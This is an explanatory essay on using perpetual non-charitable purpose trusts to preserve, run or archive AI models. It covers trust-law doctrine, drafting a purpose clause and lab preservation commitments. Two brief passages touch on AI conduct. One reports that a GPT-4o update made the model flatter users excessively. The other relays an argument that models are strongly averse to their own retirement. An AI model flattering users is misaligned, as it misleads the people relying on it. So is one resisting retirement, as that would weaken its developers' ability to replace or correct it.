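# Perpetual non-charitable purpose trusts for maintaining software and AI models

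## Why a trust normally needs a beneficiary, and the exceptions

In a non-charitable purpose trust, someone holds property to carry out a stated purpose, and no person or charity is entitled to the benefit of it. People have used such trusts to maintain graves and to feed horses and dogs, and businesses can use them to hold collateral for a loan. Some jurisdictions, including South Dakota and Delaware, now let these trusts last without a time limit. In principle, someone could therefore leave money to keep an AI model or other software stored and working long after they die. Crawford (2026) concludes in *Trust Law’s Beneficiary Problem* that the law "most likely" already permits trusts for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions. For much of the past two centuries, English lawyers and many American lawyers would have considered such a trust void, for a reason that still affects how people have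 to draft one.

### How an ordinary trust works

Suppose Anna gives her friend Ben $100,000 on terms that he invest it and use it to pay for her niece Clara's education. Anna is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and puts property into it (Delaware's and South Dakota's statutes say "trustor"). Ben is the trustee, and Clara is the beneficiary. The money is in Ben's name and a bank will treat him as its owner, but he may not spend it on himself. Lawyers say that Ben has legal title, which gives him control, and Clara has equitable title, which gives her the right to the benefit. If Ben buys a boat with the money, Clara (or an adult acting for her, if she is a child) can ask a court to make him restore the money to the trust.

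Trusts became binding because people in Clara's position gained that right to sue. *A Will for Willa Cather* (Simmons, 2018) traces this to English landowners, who could not leave land by will before 1540. They instead gave it to someone they trusted, who promised to hold it for the people they named. Some of these holders kept the land, and the common-law courts gave no remedy because they regarded the holders as its owners. The courts of equity, a separate branch of the English system, ordered the holders to keep their promises. In the older German practice from which the English one grew, the holder's duty had been only a matter of honour. The textbook definition that an English judge adopted in *Re Marshall's Will Trusts* (1945) accordingly describes a trust as an obligation to deal with property for beneficiaries, "any one of whom may enforce the obligation".

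Unlike a company, a trust in common-law countries is traditionally a relationship between people, so it can't own property itself (though American tax law does treat it as a separate person). The trustee owns the property, which has to pass to a new trustee when the old one dies or retires. A trust that lasts for centuries would need many of these transfers. *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2026) includes their cost among the reasons for making trusts legal persons.

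### The beneficiary principle

Under the beneficiary principle, a private trust needs an identifiable beneficiary who can enforce it. The standard authority is *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. Ann Cracherode left about £30,000 to the bishop to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of, and her cousins sued. At first instance in 1804, Sir William Grant held that the gift was not a valid charitable trust because benevolence and liberality covered more than charity. It also failed as a private trust because it had no beneficiary who could enforce it. "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance", he said. The money went to the next of kin.

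Grant reasoned that if the gift stood, the bishop could spend the fund as he liked, answerable to no one. He would then own it, which Cracherode had not intended. Lord Eldon upheld the decision on appeal in 1805. He said a court must be able to review how a trustee runs a trust, correct him if he runs it badly, and carry out the trust itself if he dies. A court could do none of this with objects as loose as benevolence and liberality.

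Scholars still disagree about which objection was decisive, that nobody could sue or that the purpose was too vague for a judge to apply. *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (Brown and Iwobi, 2025) sets out the competing readings. Paul Matthews takes *Morice* to be mainly about certainty. David Hayton emphasises the word "somebody" and argues that the court asked for a person who could enforce the trust, so an enforcer appointed by the settlor would do as well as a beneficiary. Lionel Smith disagrees, and treats benefit to beneficiaries as a core part of trust law that no settlor can exclude. The older case law does not fit Smith's position neatly. Brown and Iwobi relay a count of 65 English decisions upholding purpose trusts, 52 of them in the higher courts. Crawford's view is close to Hayton's. She argues that the principle was always a means of enforcement, which ensured that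 someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee.

If Hayton and Crawford are right, a purpose trust lacks only a person with the right to sue, and the law can supply one. But English judges in the twentieth century did not do so. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the property was shares in the *Observer* newspaper, and the purposes included promoting good understanding between nations and keeping newspapers independent and honest. The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952) described the case as a friendly action, brought while the trust's principal founder was alive to settle whether its provisions were valid. Mr Justice Roxburgh still held that the purposes failed, because they were too uncertain and nobody had a right that matched the trustees' duty. He was uneasy about large non-charitable funds that "no court and no department of state can control".

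In the same example with a model in place of Clara, Anna gives Ben the $100,000 "to keep this AI model running" and dies, and Ben buys the boat. The uncertainty that troubled Roxburgh is a smaller problem here, because Anna can identify the file and say fairly exactly what Ben must do with it, which nobody can do for good understanding between nations. But the other objection applies in full, because no one has a right to the model's upkeep. Under *Re Astor*, the trust therefore fails at the start and the money belongs to Anna's estate.

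### The exceptions

Charitable trusts are the oldest and largest exception. A trust to relieve poverty usually has no particular poor person as its beneficiary, and a poor person who sued for a payment would probably lack standing. Instead, the attorney general may sue the trustee on the public's behalf, although Simmons notes that American attorneys general are criticized for not doing this vigorously enough. Charitable trusts also receive tax relief and are exempt from the usual time limits. If the original purpose fails, a court can use its power of *cy pres* to redirect the money to a near equivalent.

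To get all this, the purpose must be charitable in the legal sense, which covers the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, the work of government and other things that benefit the community. A worthy or harmless purpose may not qualify. For example, *Pet Animals* (Beyer, 2000) reports that courts typically uphold a gift for an indefinite number of animals as charitable, but consistently hold that a gift for the donor's own animals is not. Courts have also been inconsistent about education. The lawyer Theodore Schroeder, who died in 1953, left an estate of about $36,000 for collecting and publishing his own writings, many of which attacked the Mormon faith. A Connecticut court accepted that spreading knowledge or beliefs through books can be charitable, but after reading one of his pamphlets, which it found nauseating, it gave the estate to his cousins. Yet a Maryland court heard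 evidence that a book was "ungodly bad" and still upheld the gift to publish it as charitable.

By the same logic, an archive that preserves old AI models for researchers to study might well count as educational. Maintaining the one model that the settlor used to talk to looks much more like feeding the settlor's own horses, so a settlor who wants that has reason to look beyond charitable trusts.

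Judges have also upheld trusts for a few non-charitable purposes, chiefly the upkeep of graves and monuments, the saying of private masses and the care of particular animals. Lawyers call these honorary trusts, or trusts of imperfect obligation. In an English case of 1842, a man had left £50 a year in his will for the keep of his black mare and asked his executor to consider himself "in honour bound" to see to it. *Re Dean*, in the late 1880s, concerned a gift of £750 a year for a man's horses and hounds, for as long as any of them lived, up to a limit of fifty years. Opponents of the trust argued that it had no beneficiary to enforce it. Mr Justice North answered that the law already allowed trusts to put up monuments, which have no beneficiary either.

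The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, gives an example of what a trustee in this position may and must do. A man leaves his dog Fido to B, with $1,000 "in trust" to support the dog for twenty years. B may spend the money on Fido without incurring liability. If B declines, nobody can make him, but he must hold the money for the dead man's estate and cannot keep it. The heirs therefore have good reason to stop B from spending the money on himself, but no reason to make him support the dog, because they receive the money if he refuses. This is poor protection for a model that somebody wants running in a hundred years, because it depends on each successive trustee being willing, and the heirs, who are best placed to watch the trustee, gain if he gives up.

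The two countries also differ on whether software could qualify. The Restatement's rule covers any specific non-charitable purpose, provided a court does not think it capricious and the trustee's power stays within the time limit. Under that rule Ben could probably look after the model if he chose to. But not every state followed the Restatement, and in Schroeder's case the court remarked that Connecticut had never recognised honorary trusts. In England the list of exceptions is closed, and one Court of Appeal judge called the existing ones "troublesome and anomalous". He was sitting in a 1959 case about Albert Endacott, who had left the residue of his estate to a Devon parish council to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The court refused to extend the exceptions to cover that gift.

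An English settlor has one other option, based on *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969). In that case a judge upheld a trust whose purpose directly or indirectly benefited people whom the court could identify, because those people could go to court themselves. A trust to keep a model available to Anna's family might be valid on that basis, as long as some family members cared to use it. The decision is controversial, but Brown and Iwobi report that it remains good law. They also cite a survey by James Brown in which clients had asked 53 per cent of the solicitors for a purpose trust in a will, so people evidently still want these trusts even though the courts mostly refuse to uphold them.

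Legislatures have addressed this problem for pets. In 1990 the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute for American states, gained a section validating trusts for the care of a pet, and nearly every state now has a pet-trust law of some kind. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for care of an animal* (2006), a trust for specific animals alive at the settlor's death is valid although no person is its beneficiary. The settlor can name someone to enforce it. If nobody the settlor named is able and willing to act, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone, and a person with a real interest in the animals' welfare may ask it to. This is Hayton's answer written into a statute. The section would not help a perpetual trust for software, because it defines "animal" to exclude plants and "inanimate objects", and because the trust ends when the last animal dies.

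General purpose-trust statutes do the same for other purposes. The Cayman Islands passed an influential one in 1997, built around an enforcer, a person with the legal right to hold the trustee to the purpose. New Hampshire, whose courts once rejected non-charitable purpose trusts, now has one statutory section for pets and another for other purposes. Scotland's 2024 Act recognises trusts for a private purpose. It lets either a person with an interest in the purpose or a "supervisor", who has the rights a beneficiary would have, ask a court to order performance. The supervisor may not also be the trustee. Official or professional bodies in Singapore (2021) and Hong Kong (2022) recommended similar laws, but neither place had passed one when Brown and Iwobi wrote. England had not either, and the Law Commission's project on modernising trust law was on hold.

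Whether Anna can solve her problem depends on where she makes the trust. Under a general statute, she can appoint somebody to cure the defect that invalidated the *Observer* trust. A statute that removes the need for a beneficiary may still leave time limits in place.

### Why the model cannot be the beneficiary

Naming the model itself as the beneficiary may seem simpler, but a similar gift to a dog failed in California in 1968. Thelma Russell's handwritten will left everything she owned to her friend Chester Quinn and her dog, Roxy Russell. The trial court tried to save the gift by reading it as a gift to Quinn alone, with a hope that he would look after Roxy. The Supreme Court of California held that the will's wording was too plain for that reading. Half the estate had been left to Roxy, and because a dog cannot take under a will, that half passed to a niece.

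The law classes a dog as property, and one piece of property cannot own another. Beyer points out that this can defeat a trust that names an animal as its beneficiary, because the animal can neither hold the equitable title nor sue the trustee. An AI model is in the same position, because the law treats it as a thing that people own, consisting of computer files and any legal rights attached to them. Neither English law nor the law of any American state makes it a legal person.

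A model's intelligence does not affect whether it can be a beneficiary. A newborn child can be one because the child is a legal person, and a court can appoint an adult to sue in the child's name. A present-day model could draft the complaint against Ben, probably well, but it could not be the claimant. Simmons remarks that in law a trust for a puppy is more like a trust for a toaster than one for an infant. Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, argues that an AI system cannot be a trustee either, because of the duties a trustee has.

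Legal status can change. Crawford (2026), in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, discusses American states where fetal-personhood laws might allow embryos to be beneficiaries of trusts. Babcock (2026), in *Private Functional Wildlife Trusts*, proposes trusts with wild animals as the beneficiaries. But a settlor who wants a valid trust now cannot rely on AI models gaining a legal status they may never have. She has to name the model's upkeep as the trust's purpose and choose a governing law that allows such purpose trusts.

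### What there is to keep up

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of code and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developers produce by training the model on data. The weights do nothing until a computer uses them to calculate an answer from the user's words. This step, called inference, takes expensive specialised chips and a good deal of electricity for a large model. Hosting means providing the machines that store and run the files, whether the trustee owns them or rents them from a company. "Keeping the model" can therefore mean storing the files safely, keeping them in a state where somebody could start the model again, or running it at all hours for anyone who wants to talk to it. These options differ enormously in cost and in how many things can go wrong.

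Suppose Anna has a copy of a model that she is free to pass on, and money to leave with it. Can she bind successive trustees whom she will never meet to do one of those things, and for how long?

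## Writing the purpose and putting the model into the trust

Anna's instruction "to keep this AI model running" doesn't specify how much she wants Ben to do. If the trust deed doesn't specify this either, Ben can choose the reading that costs least, and anyone who complains will struggle to show that he is wrong.

### What "keeping the model" can mean

At a minimum, Anna can ask Ben to store the model. He must keep complete copies of the weights and code in several places, check them periodically for corruption, and move them to new devices before the old ones fail. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public.

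Intact files can still become useless. Weights work only with other software, such as the program that cuts text into the units the model processes and the driver for a particular kind of chip. Programmers call these dependencies, and their makers often stop supporting them within a few years. Anna may therefore want Ben to keep the model in working order. He then has to preserve the dependencies, record their exact versions, and test the model from time to time. When the old chips disappear, he has to pay someone to adapt the code to new ones (porting) or to write an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine.

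Commenters on a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, disagreed about how heavy this burden would be. One suggested that laboratories restart old models from time to time, and another objected that this would cost nearly as much as running them full-time. The response was that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly restart would need very little computing unless the dependencies were hard to install. That seems right for a trust with a handful of users, and Ben would mostly be paying for skilled labour.

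If Anna wants the model to run on request, Ben must start it for the people she names within a set time and shut it down afterwards. He needs to know how long they may use it and what he should refuse. Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying subscribers. Developers can request access through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model.

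Continuous running is hard to define. Ben must keep a machine switched on and secure, with a spare ready, whether or not anyone uses it. But a chatbot model does no calculation until someone asks it something; the program just sits in memory. If Anna wants the model to be doing something all the time, she has to say what, such as discussing books that Ben gives it or writing to itself. Otherwise "continuously" means only that the model is always available.

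An AI companion, a chatbot that its user treats as a friend or partner, needs more than any of this, because its character comes from written instructions (the persona), stored memories and the chat history as well as from the weights. A user can keep some of these parts and lose others. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model whose conversational manner many users loved, from ChatGPT in February 2026, existing conversations were to move automatically to GPT-5.2, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Cleans Up ChatGPT Lineup, Drops GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models*. Users would keep their history but get a different model. A persona can lose its model in the same way. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026 both in ordinary chats and in GPTs, the customised chatbots that users build.

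For a companion, Ben must preserve the persona, the memories, the chats and the software that feeds them to the model. He also has to decide whether the memory keeps growing. If Clara talks to the companion after Anna's death and it stores what she tells it, it gradually stops being the one Anna knew. If Ben freezes the memory on the day Anna dies, the companion won't remember any of its later conversations with Clara. Either choice is defensible, but Anna should make it herself rather than leave it to Ben.

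### Whether the purpose is valid

The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, requires a trust's purposes to be lawful, not contrary to public policy, and possible to achieve. Bermuda's 1989 Act requires a purpose that is "specific, reasonable and possible". South Dakota's *Trusts for noncharitable purposes* expressly requires only a lawful one. The purpose must also be certain enough for a court to supervise the trustee, as Lord Eldon held in *Morice*, and a court may refuse to help with a purpose it considers capricious.

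Storage is lawful as long as Ben has the right to copy the files. Running the model exposes him to more legal risk, because he may be liable for what strangers do with it, and a companion's chat history will contain private details about people other than Anna. Governments may also restrict some models later. Anna can tell Ben to go back to only storing the model if running it becomes illegal, so that the whole trust doesn't fail.

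A storage purpose is easy to state with certainty, because a judge can find out whether the copies exist and match the original. If the model is to run on request, the deed has to identify the users and set a time limit. If it is to run continuously, the deed has to state how much interruption is allowed. For example, a requirement that the model be available 99 per cent of the time allows Ben about three and a half days of interruption a year. A judge would have almost no standard to apply to an instruction to keep a companion "as she was". Even a purpose that names a concrete object can be too uncertain. Simmons cites a 1948 Montana case in which a woman had left directions to build and run a hotel as her memorial, and the court held them invalid partly for lack of certainty.

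The requirement that a purpose be possible is mainly about money. Simmons reads the word "possible" in Bermuda's Act as inviting courts to ask whether a trust has too little money. If $100,000 cannot keep the model running continuously, a trust with only that purpose may fail at the outset. The same fund might be ample for storing the model, so Anna would do better to rank her purposes and let Ben move to the next one if the fund cannot cover the first.

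Capriciousness is the hardest of these to plan for, and Simmons calls the rules against it the "most formidable foes" of a settlor with unusual wishes. He finds that judges are noticeably less deferential to non-charitable purpose trusts than to other trusts. Courts have refused to uphold trusts to keep a clock in repair (Rhode Island, 1891), to preserve a portrait (England, 1901) and to maintain the testator's house (a Canadian appeal, 1914), and a leading treatise attributes all three refusals to the settlors' capricious motives. These trusts are uncomfortably similar to Anna's plan, since each was meant to maintain a particular thing its owner was fond of. A modern purpose-trust statute should make a court slower to reject a trust as capricious, but the words "lawful" and "reasonable" still leave a judge some discretion.

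### Giving reasons

Louise Woodruff Johnston, who owned a house at 4 Kingsbury Place in St. Louis, died in January 1973. Her will directed her executor to raze the house, sell the land and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. Neighbours sued to stop the demolition. The house and land together were worth $40,000. The empty lot would fetch at most $5,000 and the demolition would cost $4,350, which would have left the estate at most $650. The Missouri Court of Appeals, in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co* (1975), ruled two to one for the neighbours. The majority found "no reason, good or bad" for the order in the will or the record, and held that carrying it out was against public policy.

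The majority relied on a passage in the Restatement of Trusts. A living owner may treat her property as capriciously as she likes, but she bears the loss, which usually restrains her. A trustee or executor who follows a dead person's order loses nothing, so the law has to supply the restraint. The Restatement's example is a gift of $1,000 in trust to throw the money into the sea. Ben likewise loses nothing when he pays for electricity out of a fund he may not spend on himself.

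Judge Clemens dissented. He said the majority was claiming "psychic knowledge" of Johnston's motives, when the record didn't show them. She could have razed the house while she was alive, and he saw nothing to stop her ordering it in her will. His view of her silence is arguably fairer, but it lost. If Johnston had written a few sentences about why she wanted the house gone, the majority could not have used its best phrase. The result might still have been the same, because the court also gave weight to an estimated $10,000 fall in the value of adjoining property, the architecture of the street and the city's shortage of housing.

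Anna's trust destroys nothing and doesn't harm her neighbours, so *Eyerman* is not a direct precedent against it. Two older cases that the majority cited are closer to hers. In *Brown v Burdett* (1882), an English judge struck down a direction to brick up a house and leave it sealed for twenty years. In 1915 a Scottish court refused to let Miss M'Caig's estate pay for eleven statues of her family in a tower from which she had excluded the public. She had no living relatives to see them, and the court objected to spending money for ever on "merely gratifying an absurd whim". A model that runs constantly on a machine nobody can access would closely resemble those statues. The best protection is probably to let people use the model and to say so in the deed.

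Anna should also say why she wants the model kept. Anthropic's preservation commitments list several drawbacks of retiring a model, and two would suit a trust deed well: some users value a particular model even when better ones exist, and researchers still have much to learn from old ones. Anthropic adds, "most speculatively", that retirement might matter morally to the models themselves. Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs, goes much further in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that many models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them is in effect disrespectful. A settlor who believes this can include it, but it shouldn't be the only reason in the deed, because a judge who thinks that nobody can wrong a computer program would give it no weight. The South Dakota statute lets a court look at outside evidence of the settlor's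 intent, so letters could help there, but a sentence in the deed is safer.

### Whether a changed copy is still the model

For legal purposes, a horse is the same horse throughout its life, but it is less obvious that a model remains the same model, because Ben will probably have to alter it to keep it usable.

He might compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller copy runs on much cheaper equipment, but the rounding changes some of its answers. He might port it to new chips, which doesn't change the weights but can still change an occasional answer, because different chips round their intermediate results differently. Or he might fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning deliberately changes the weights, and even a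 little can give a model a noticeably different manner.

A product name does not identify which of these copies counts. If a deed required Ben to preserve "GPT-4o", for example, he would not know which version to keep. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), follows the users who have campaigned to save that model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and it began to flatter users excessively, so the company reversed the update within days. That September, users found that a different model was answering some of their emotional conversations although they had selected GPT-4o. One group of campaigners now asks specifically for the weights of the March 2025 version. Developers also had versions dated May, August and November 2024.

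Anna can identify the files exactly with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string. Ben, or anyone checking on him, can run the formula on the stored copy and compare the result with the string in the deed. Few trust duties are so easy for a court to verify. But the check fails for every altered copy, including one that Ben has merely converted to a new file format. A hash also cannot repair a damaged file, so Ben needs several copies. Over a very long period, people may learn to forge files that match a given hash. They can already make two different files with the same hash under some older formulas. Ben should therefore add hashes from newer formulas while he can still trust the old ones.

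A behavioural test allows more variation. Anna records, say, 500 questions with the model's answers, and Ben may use any copy whose answers are close enough. OpenAI similarly advises customers replacing a retired model to put representative requests to both models and compare the results. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the test has to fix the random settings or compare the probabilities that each copy assigns to the possible next words. Even then, it covers only what Anna thought to ask, and someone could train an unrelated model to pass it. A judge would need an expert's help to resolve a dispute.

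Under a successor rule, the deed names a replacement model or a person who will choose one. OpenAI's retirement schedule similarly pairs each outgoing model with a "recommended replacement", which for GPT-4o is gpt-6-luna. The rule is clear and cheap to follow, and it would suit Anna if all she wanted was a good tutor for Clara. But it doesn't preserve the original model's identity. By October 2026, according to QbitAI, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available, and few of them would probably accept gpt-6-luna as the same model.

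Anna can combine these methods. Files can be copied perfectly, so Ben can keep the original untouched and make working copies from it. Anna can then apply the hash to the original and the behavioural test to the working copies. She needs a successor rule only if she would rather have a different model than no model.

### A specimen clause

Suppose Anna wants the files stored, tested and available on request. Her purpose clause might read:

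> 1. The purpose of this trust is to preserve the Model and make it available for use. The Model is the set of files listed, with their hashes, in Schedule A.
>
> 2. The Trustee shall keep three complete copies of the Model, in at least two countries, and shall check each copy against Schedule A every year.
>
> 3. The Trustee shall start the Model every year. For this clause and clause 4, the Trustee may use a compressed or converted copy if its answers to the questions in Schedule B are substantially the same as those recorded there. The Trustee shall not train the Model further.
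>
> 4. So far as the fund reasonably allows, the Trustee shall run the Model within fourteen days for any descendant of mine, or any researcher, who asks.
>
> 5. If clause 3 or 4 becomes unlawful or impracticable, the Trustee shall continue to perform clause 2. The Trustee shall not substitute another model.
>
> 6. I make this trust because I have used the Model daily for eleven years, my family wish to go on consulting it, and historians may want to study it.

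The words "substantially the same" in clause 3 are the most likely to cause a dispute. Ben makes the compressed copy and, as the clause stands, also judges whether it meets that standard. Anna could set a numerical threshold and have somebody else run the test.

Clause 4 protects the trust from failing as impossible, but "so far as the fund reasonably allows" also gives a lazy trustee an excuse never to start the machine for anyone. "Researcher" has no definition. The mention of descendants might help in England, where *Re Denley* upheld a purpose that benefited people whom the court could identify. Elsewhere, someone could use it to argue that the descendants are beneficiaries, which would make this a hybrid purpose trust, with beneficiaries as well as a purpose. Anna should say whether she intends that.

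The numbers in clause 2 are easy to enforce now, but by 2150 people might store data in a way that makes "three copies" meaningless. Clause 5 has a more serious problem, which is that Ben must keep guarding the files even if nobody can run the Model any more, unless another part of the deed lets him stop.

If Anna's family loses interest, an heir who wants the money will quote the reasons in clause 6 against the trust. The clause refers to historians partly because that reason doesn't depend on anyone now living. If the Model is a companion, Schedule A must also list the persona and memory files, and the clause needs a rule on whether the memory may grow.

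### What the trustee can own

The South Dakota statute expressly allows a trust to own the thing it exists to maintain. In practice, what Ben can own depends on how Anna got the model.

The simplest case is an open-weight model, one whose developer lets the public download the weights. Digital Watch's *OpenAI moves to challenge Meta and China with open-weight models* reports that OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Developers may download, adapt and deploy them commercially, and the smaller one runs on standard machines. Ben would hold a copy of the files and a licence to use them. He could not stop others from using the same model, but Anna does not need him to. Some other developers' licences are narrower and may not be transferable, so it is safer for Ben to download his own copy and accept the licence himself than to rely on Anna's.

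A person or company that trained a model can transfer whatever rights it has in the weights and code. The extent of those rights is unsettled, because a training process produces the weights automatically and copyright law generally requires a human author. The owner may have to rely on secrecy and contracts rather than copyright. If Anna fine-tuned an open-weight model, she can give Ben her changes, but the original developer's licence still governs the rest.

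The trust can also own computers and the money to replace them when they wear out. Other useful things are harder to transfer. A web address is registered for a fixed number of years, and someone else can take it if Ben forgets to renew. Accounts with storage companies often can't be passed on, so Ben should open his own. If Anna has encrypted the files, the trust can't serve her purpose without the key, and she should not leave the only copy of the key with one trustee, who may die suddenly.

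Settlors also often want to forbid things. Simmons imagines the owner of a restored 1963 Ford Thunderbird who wants to stop every future owner from modifying it, and concludes that courts would probably not enforce the ban against someone who received the car as a gift. A trust partly solves this problem, because each trustee takes the property subject to the trust's terms. But courts dislike terms that forbid trustees to sell. In 1947 a Connecticut court refused to let a woman's house be kept forever as a depository for her ashes and her daughter's, because her plan restrained its sale. Anna can ban further training of her archived copy, but she has no good reason to ban the sale of a particular computer or building, and the courts' dislike of such bans is a good reason to avoid one.

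### Models that only a company can run

Most people who grow attached to a chatbot have never had a copy of its weights. The developer keeps them on its own computers, and the user pays for access. A trust for such a model can hold money and a contract for access, but the contract gives the trust very few rights.

OpenAI's services agreement gives a business customer a non-exclusive right to use the services while the agreement lasts. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, the customer's remedy under the relevant clause is to end the agreement. Anna also could not put $100,000 worth of prepaid credits into the trust, because OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* prohibit any sale, gift or other transfer of them.

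The developer also decides when to retire the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, at least three for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews, all subject to safety and legal concerns. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that two versions of GPT-4o would shut down on January 14, 2027. A customer's fine-tuned version of a hosted model shuts down when the underlying model does. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. A rich trust could ask for that, but Ben would still need OpenAI to agree.

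Users can sometimes persuade a company to keep a model available for a while. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had withdrawn GPT-4o and then brought it back after hearing from subscribers, some of whom needed more time to adjust. It later retired the model from ChatGPT anyway. Governments can also interrupt access. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the United States suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for some weeks on national-security grounds.

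A deed for a hosted model should therefore require Ben to pay for access while it lasts and specify what he must do with the money afterwards. It could also require him to obtain the weights if the developer ever releases them, but he can do nothing to bring about their release.

### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic's commitment of November 4, 2025 covers the weights of all publicly released models and, from then on, of models the company uses heavily internally. It lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

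Anthropic's promise has two gaps for Anna's purposes. First, Anthropic promised to store the weights but not to run them, explaining that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in line with their number. When it kept Opus 3 available in 2026, it added that it was not committing to do the same for every model, and on its *Model deprecations* page it says only that it hopes to make past models public again at some point. Second, the promise was made to the world at large and is not a contract with Anna or Ben, so they would probably have no claim if Anthropic changed its policy. The announcement also makes no provision for the weights if the company closes. A perpetual trust would be most useful then, but it could do nothing without a copy of the weights.

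OpenAI has promised less. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked it to release GPT-4o's March 2025 weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. QbitAI reported in October that the campaigners had received no response. One of them, who posts as BlueBeba, has proposed that OpenAI release only the finished weights of retired models and keep its training data and methods secret. This would help a trust more than any promise to preserve, because Ben could hold the files himself. There is some precedent, since Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of two older Grok models in 2024 and 2025, according to the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*.

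### When a charitable trust is better

Some arguments for saving GPT-4o concern the public more than its users. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, compares deleting the model to deleting the source documents of a historical period, because researchers will want to study how millions of people first talked to an AI. A trust for such research may well be charitable.

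A settlor who can honestly describe her purpose as charitable gains more than tax relief and the attorney general's supervision. Simmons notes that charitable trusts face a low threshold of certainty, so "to preserve historically significant AI models for research" would probably be certain enough without a schedule of hashes. Charitable purposes also seem to attract less scrutiny for capriciousness than other purposes, though not none, as Simmons suggests, since he cites a 1964 Pennsylvania case in which the court called a charitable trust's order to save up income for 400 years absurd. An archive open to scholars would look much less capricious than a private machine, which is closer to Miss M'Caig's tower.

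The charitable route works best for storage and occasional research use, especially for a model that many people used. It is a poor fit if Anna cares about one model in particular, because a judge using *cy pres* might reasonably decide that money for a model nobody can run any longer should go to preserving a different one. Historians would hardly mind that change, but Anna might regard it as the end of her trust.

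A companion is an even worse fit. Its memory holds her private conversations, and if only her relatives may use it, it is hard to see a public benefit. If Anna wants both, she could give a copy of the weights to a university archive and leave the persona, the memories and a separate fund to Ben on a non-charitable purpose trust. The archive's copy would also be a backup if Ben lost his.

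## Time limits on trusts and the statutes that removed them

Anna's specimen deed requires Ben and his successors to check the Model's files every year, with no end date. Even where the law allows a trust without a beneficiary, older rules limit how long she can commit money this way. One rule limits when people's rights to the property can take effect, another limits how long the trust can last, and a third limits how long it can save its income. A legislature can repeal one of these rules and leave the others in force.

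### When an interest vests

The best-known time limit on trusts is the rule against perpetuities. Simmons quotes the American scholar John Chipman Gray's classic wording of the rule: "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all", no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the donor created the interest.

An interest is a present or future right to property. It has vested once a particular person holds it and has only to wait for the property. Suppose Anna leaves a house to Clara for life and then to Clara's cousin David. David can't move in until Clara dies, but his interest vests on the day of the gift because he is a known person with no condition to meet. If he dies before Clara, the house goes to his estate when she dies. Suppose instead that the house goes after Clara's death to "the first of Clara's grandchildren to qualify as a doctor". Clara is still a child,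 so nobody knows who that will be, or whether any grandchild will qualify. This interest is called contingent, and it vests only when a grandchild qualifies.

A judge applying the rule considers whether, as of the day of the gift, the interest could possibly vest too late. Clara might grow up and have a son, everyone now alive might die soon after his birth, and the son's daughter might qualify as a doctor fifty years later. That possibility, however unlikely, makes the gift to the grandchild void from the start. The words "if at all" mean that the interest need not vest, so the rule requires only certainty that it will either vest or fail by the deadline.

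The judges who developed the rule in the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* (1682) thought that a donor should be able to provide for the relatives he knew and for the next generation until they came of age. The period therefore covers the lifetimes of people alive at the time of the gift, called lives in being, plus 21 years for the next generation to grow up.

A trust can satisfy this rule and still last a very long time. In *Renner's Estate*, a 1946 Pennsylvania case, a woman left the residue of her estate in trust to maintain her pets and bury them in Francisvale Cemetery. After the last pet was buried, the remaining money was to go to Mary Faiss Riesing. The court rejected a challenge under the rule against perpetuities. Riesing was a named person with no condition to meet, so her interest vested at once, even though she might have to wait many years for the money.

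By the same reasoning, Gray's rule alone would not stop Anna from setting up a trust that requires Ben to keep the Model running for ever. If she names David to take whatever is left should the trust ever end, his interest vests immediately. If she names nobody, the right to whatever is left stays with her and passes to her estate, and the law also treats a right that the donor keeps as vested.

### When a purpose trust has to end

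A limit on vesting eventually weakens a dead person's control over a family trust, because someone gains full rights to the property. A purpose trust may never give anyone those rights. Courts therefore developed the duration rule, which requires a non-charitable purpose trust to be certain to end within the same period of lives in being plus 21 years. The law professor Adam Hirsch, on whom Simmons relies here, found that courts apply the rule unanimously. *Renner's Estate* fits that finding poorly because, by Simmons's account, the court considered only vesting and not how long the pets might live.

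The duration rule has no settled name, and Simmons calls it a "shadowy twin" of the rule against perpetuities. The resemblance can mislead anyone drafting a repeal. If a statute abolishes only "the common-law rule against perpetuities", Anna's heirs could argue that the duration rule is a different rule and still applies, so her trust is void because it has no certain end. Ben could reply that the legislature plainly meant to allow perpetual trusts, and that a limit borrowed from the old rule should be abolished with it. The statute's wording would favor the heirs, but a court would not settle the question until after Anna's death.

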